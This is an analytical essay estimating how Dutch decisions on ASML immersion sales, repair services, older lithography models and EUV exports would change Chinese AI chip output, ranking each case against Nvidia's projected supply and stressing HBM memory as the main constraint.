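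Lithography matters indirectly through memory. CXMT has no EUV machines, so it prints its best DRAM with immersion multi-patterning, and James argues that this makes lithography the limit on its growth. HBM starts as ordinary DRAM, but stacking it takes other equipment. CXMT should be able to start about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use only 30,000 of them for HBM. For now, CXMT could gain more HBM from better stacking tools and higher yields than from more lithography machines. More lithography machines would still help by letting CXMT make more HBM without selling less ordinary memory.

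### If new immersion sales continue

ASML can still sell China some immersion machines under Dutch licence, and officials in Washington are worried about future shipments. *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes reports that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of 2026.

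Suppose China buys 45 immersion machines a year, about a third of ASML's expected shipments for 2026. These should go to memory makers and factories for older chips, but suppose one in ten ends up printing AI chips. Once running, those four or five machines would each print 660,000 Ascend 950s a year, adding about 3 million chips in total, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

That would more than double Huawei's current computing output, but only if it had enough memory for the chips. Because HBM is scarce, Huawei would have to store most of the additional dies or use them in the version with slower memory. Doubling production of that version to 1.5 million would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of what Nvidia makes in 2026.

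An ASML order approved in early 2027 would probably add few AI chips before 2029. ASML is short of machines, a factory needs several months to install and test one, and SMIC then takes eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished chip.

### If ASML keeps repairing machines or stops

Repairs affect the machines China already has, so a change in the rules on repairs could matter sooner. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the advanced foreign tools in Chinese factories to stop working within a year of losing service. IO+ makes the milder claim that yields would fall within 12 to 18 months. Neither gives a calculation or a past case to support its figure.

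There is good reason to expect a slower decline. ASML hires most of its field engineers locally, and ChinaTalk points out that they would still be in China if the company left, probably on higher salaries. Unauthorised suppliers already copy and sell parts for chipmaking tools. Chinese factories have also spent the past two years improving their installed machines through unofficial channels, according to Tom's Hardware. China has about 300 immersion machines and can take some apart to repair others.

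But some parts are very hard to copy. Beijing RSLaser, China's main maker of lithography lasers, has a 193 nm prototype intended for machines that make 90 nm and 65 nm chips. James considers it generations behind what a 28 nm immersion machine needs. TrendForce expects outside repair firms would struggle with precision components and proprietary software even if factories had stockpiled parts. Local engineers also sometimes need help from specialists in the Netherlands, which ASML might no longer be able to provide.

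The closest thing to a test of what happens when servicing stops came in October 2022, when American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese factories. The factories did not fail within a year, and SMIC went on to expand its 7 nm production. This is strong evidence that losing service does not generally make factories collapse, but it is weaker evidence about losing ASML's service. Japanese and Chinese firms could take over much of the work on etching and deposition tools, but nobody outside ASML knows its machines nearly as well as ASML does.

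The machines seem most likely to fail gradually, perhaps a fifth of those still running each year, so about half would still work after three years. If SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month when the ban began and used them all for AI chips, it could make about 12 million H100-equivalents a year, given enough memory. That annual capacity would fall by about 2.4 million in the first year and by a total of nearly 6 million by the end of the third.

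Worse maintenance would also increase defects, which would reduce the yield of large AI chips more than that of small chips. If defect density doubled from 0.14 to 0.28 per cm², the yield of a 400 mm² die would fall from 57% to 33%, while the yield of a 140 mm² phone chip would fall from 82% to 68%.

China could protect its AI chip production for a while by reserving its best machines for it at the expense of other products, because AI chips require so few machines. Memory would be harder to protect, because a servicing ban that covered CXMT would also slow growth in the output of HBM, the memory Huawei needs most.

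If the Dutch instead allowed more repairs and upgrades, output would rise modestly. A machine that worked 70% of the time instead of 60% would print about 17% more wafers. Upgrading a machine from 275 to 330 wafers an hour would add 20%. But these gains would come within months, without new buildings or machines.

### If the Dutch free the older immersion models

The Dutch government could remove the NXT:1970i and 1980i from its national list. Patel and colleagues consider the 1980 series perfectly capable of making 7 nm chips, and finer ones if a government is willing to subsidise slow output and low yields.

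China's orders before the Dutch listed these models suggest how many it would buy if controls were loosened. Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, while orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which already needed a Dutch licence, fell to zero. China might therefore return to buying about 90 immersion machines a year, twice the number in the previous example.

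SMIC could also buy machines openly for its 7 nm lines if the United States did not intervene. If a quarter of the 90 machines went to AI chips, one year's purchases would eventually support about 7.5 million H100-equivalents a year, or 6 million more than under continued licensing. ASML may not be able to deliver 90 machines to China at first. James reports that the company expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, and memory makers in other countries also want them.

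The new machines would take roughly two years to start producing AI chips, about as long as those sold under licence. Chinese memory makers would probably be among the largest buyers. That would eventually help China produce HBM, though CXMT would still have to install the stacking tools.

### If ASML sells EUV machines

EUV would let SMIC make denser chips than it can print economically now. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

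Immersion machines have not reached their physical limit, however. The tightest wires in TSMC's 5 nm process repeat every 28 nm. A factory can print a pattern that repeats every 112 nm, then use multi-patterning to divide that spacing by four. Each printed line is 56 nm wide, half the printed spacing, so the Rayleigh equation gives a k1 of 56 × 1.35 / 193, or 0.39, which is above the minimum of 0.25. SemiAnalysis used this result to argue that stopping China from reaching 5 nm would require blocking immersion machines as well as EUV.

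SMIC has since moved in that direction. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a 2025 Huawei phone chip for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and found that its wires repeat every 32.5 nm. They judged SMIC's process as dense as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, but more complex and harder to control. The phone chip's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 watt. A good deal of that gap comes from TSMC's more advanced processes, and part of it from Apple's better design.

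EUV would therefore help China by making production cheaper and chips better, more than by suddenly letting it make 5 nm chips. If ASML sold SMIC ten machines, each machine supported 20,000 wafers a year, and SMIC got twice as much computing power from each wafer, the machines would produce about 6.6 million H100-equivalents a year. The gain would grow with further sales, and AI Futures Project thinks China might eventually want more than 100 EUV machines a year.

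SMIC would probably need four or five years after receiving EUV machines to begin large-scale production with them. TSMC began 5 nm production three years after ASML started shipping its first EUV model for mass production. If the Dutch approved a sale in 2027 and ASML delivered in 2028, SMIC might begin large-scale production in 2032 or 2033.

A later Dutch government would have time to tighten the controls again and cut off ASML's parts, which EUV machines depend on heavily. But that would not undo all the damage, because Chinese engineers could still study a complete working machine for years, which would help the Chinese government's own EUV project.

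### Ranking the changes

The table compares the cases. Its amounts assume that China has enough memory for every chip it prints, so they overstate what would happen in the next two or three years.

| Dutch decision | H100-equivalents a year at stake | Delay | Rank before 2029 | Rank after 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let repairs continue instead of stopping them | 2.4 million in the first year, nearly 6 million by the third | Months | 1 | 3 |
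| Free the older immersion models | 6 million more for each year of purchases | About two years | 2 | 2 |
| Keep licensing about 45 immersion machines a year | 1.5 million for each year of purchases | About two years | 3 | 4 |
| Sell EUV machines | 6.6 million for every ten machines | Five years or more | 4 | 1 |

Allowing EUV sales would matter least in the short term because it would add no chips before about 2032. In the long term it would matter most, because China could buy many machines and each would do more than an immersion machine. For a reader who expects AI to be decisive by 2030, repairs are therefore a bigger concern than EUV.

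Repairs rank lower in the long term because Chinese engineers would probably learn to do more of the work themselves, though this is a guess. Newly sold machines would still need maintenance. If the Dutch sold EUV machines and then refused to service them, SMIC would gain little from buying them.

The gap between the two immersion cases depends on the assumption that few licensed machines end up making AI chips. If a quarter of them did, as assumed in the case where older models are freed from licensing, continued licensing would add 3.7 million H100-equivalents for each year of purchases. Freeing the older models would then double the gain instead of multiplying it by five.

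### How much would defeat the denial strategy

The denial strategy has no official figure for how many advanced chips would be too many for China to make. Comparing China's output with American supply is more useful than just counting chips, because both countries' needs are growing.

Nvidia's output is a convenient stand-in for American supply, although Nvidia also sells to other countries and American companies also buy chips from Google, AMD and others. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, roughly doubling each year. At that pace, a country that makes a tenth as much as Nvidia is about three years behind in volume.

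The table shows what China would need to reach different shares of Nvidia's 2028 output. It assumes that a wafer gives 16.5 H100-equivalents, as with the Ascend 950, and that each immersion machine supports 20,000 wafers a year.

| Share of Nvidia's 2028 output | H100-equivalents | Years behind | Advanced wafers a month | Immersion machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 million | 6 | 5,000 | 3 |
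| 10% | 10 million | 3 | 50,000 | 30 |
| 25% | 25 million | 2 | 126,000 | 76 |
| 100% | 100 million | 0 | 505,000 | 300 |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to be at about 1% in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. Memory is the obstacle, since the wafers for 10% would fit within the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027, though AI chips would take up more than 60% of it. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could reach 11% by smuggling ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide, which would cost more than $40 billion a year.

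It would be reasonable to say the strategy had failed if China's output reached a quarter of Nvidia's. China would then be about two years behind in volume and could both train large models and run them for many users. The strategy would have partly failed if China's output reached a tenth of Nvidia's. China would then be making nearly half as much computing power as Nvidia made in 2026, probably enough for a few leading developers but not for its whole economy.

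Parity would take about 500,000 advanced wafers a month. Nikkei's sources say Beijing wants to add about that much capacity by 2030. But on these assumptions, the factories would need about 300 immersion machines for AI chips alone, as many as China seems to have for all purposes. China cannot reach that target unless ASML supplies many more machines or Chinese firms rapidly increase their own production of them.

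Lifting Dutch controls on the older models could help China move from a tenth to a quarter, which would take 46 more machines. If 22 or 23 went to AI chips each year from 2027, China would have enough machines after about two years and the chips by about 2031. But China could also reassign 46 machines it already has without a new Dutch licence for the machines themselves, in which case Dutch decisions about repairs would matter more than decisions about sales.

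Memory would still limit China's output in either case. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, even if China's production of high-bandwidth memory grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2028, and Nvidia's output will probably have grown further by 2030.

These comparisons also overstate how well Chinese chips perform, because they count the calculations a chip could do in theory, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. But Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running a model than for training it. By that measure, its output from Chinese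 HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%.

Lithography could matter more if Huawei paired less memory with each processor, or if AI developers found ways to use less memory. The supply of wafers from SMIC might then limit Huawei's output. The same could happen if Washington let Chinese firms buy foreign HBM as part of a trade deal. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. If the Dutch also stopped restricting the older immersion models, each machine that went to a factory making AI chips could add about 330,000 H100-equivalents a year, since memory would not limit production.
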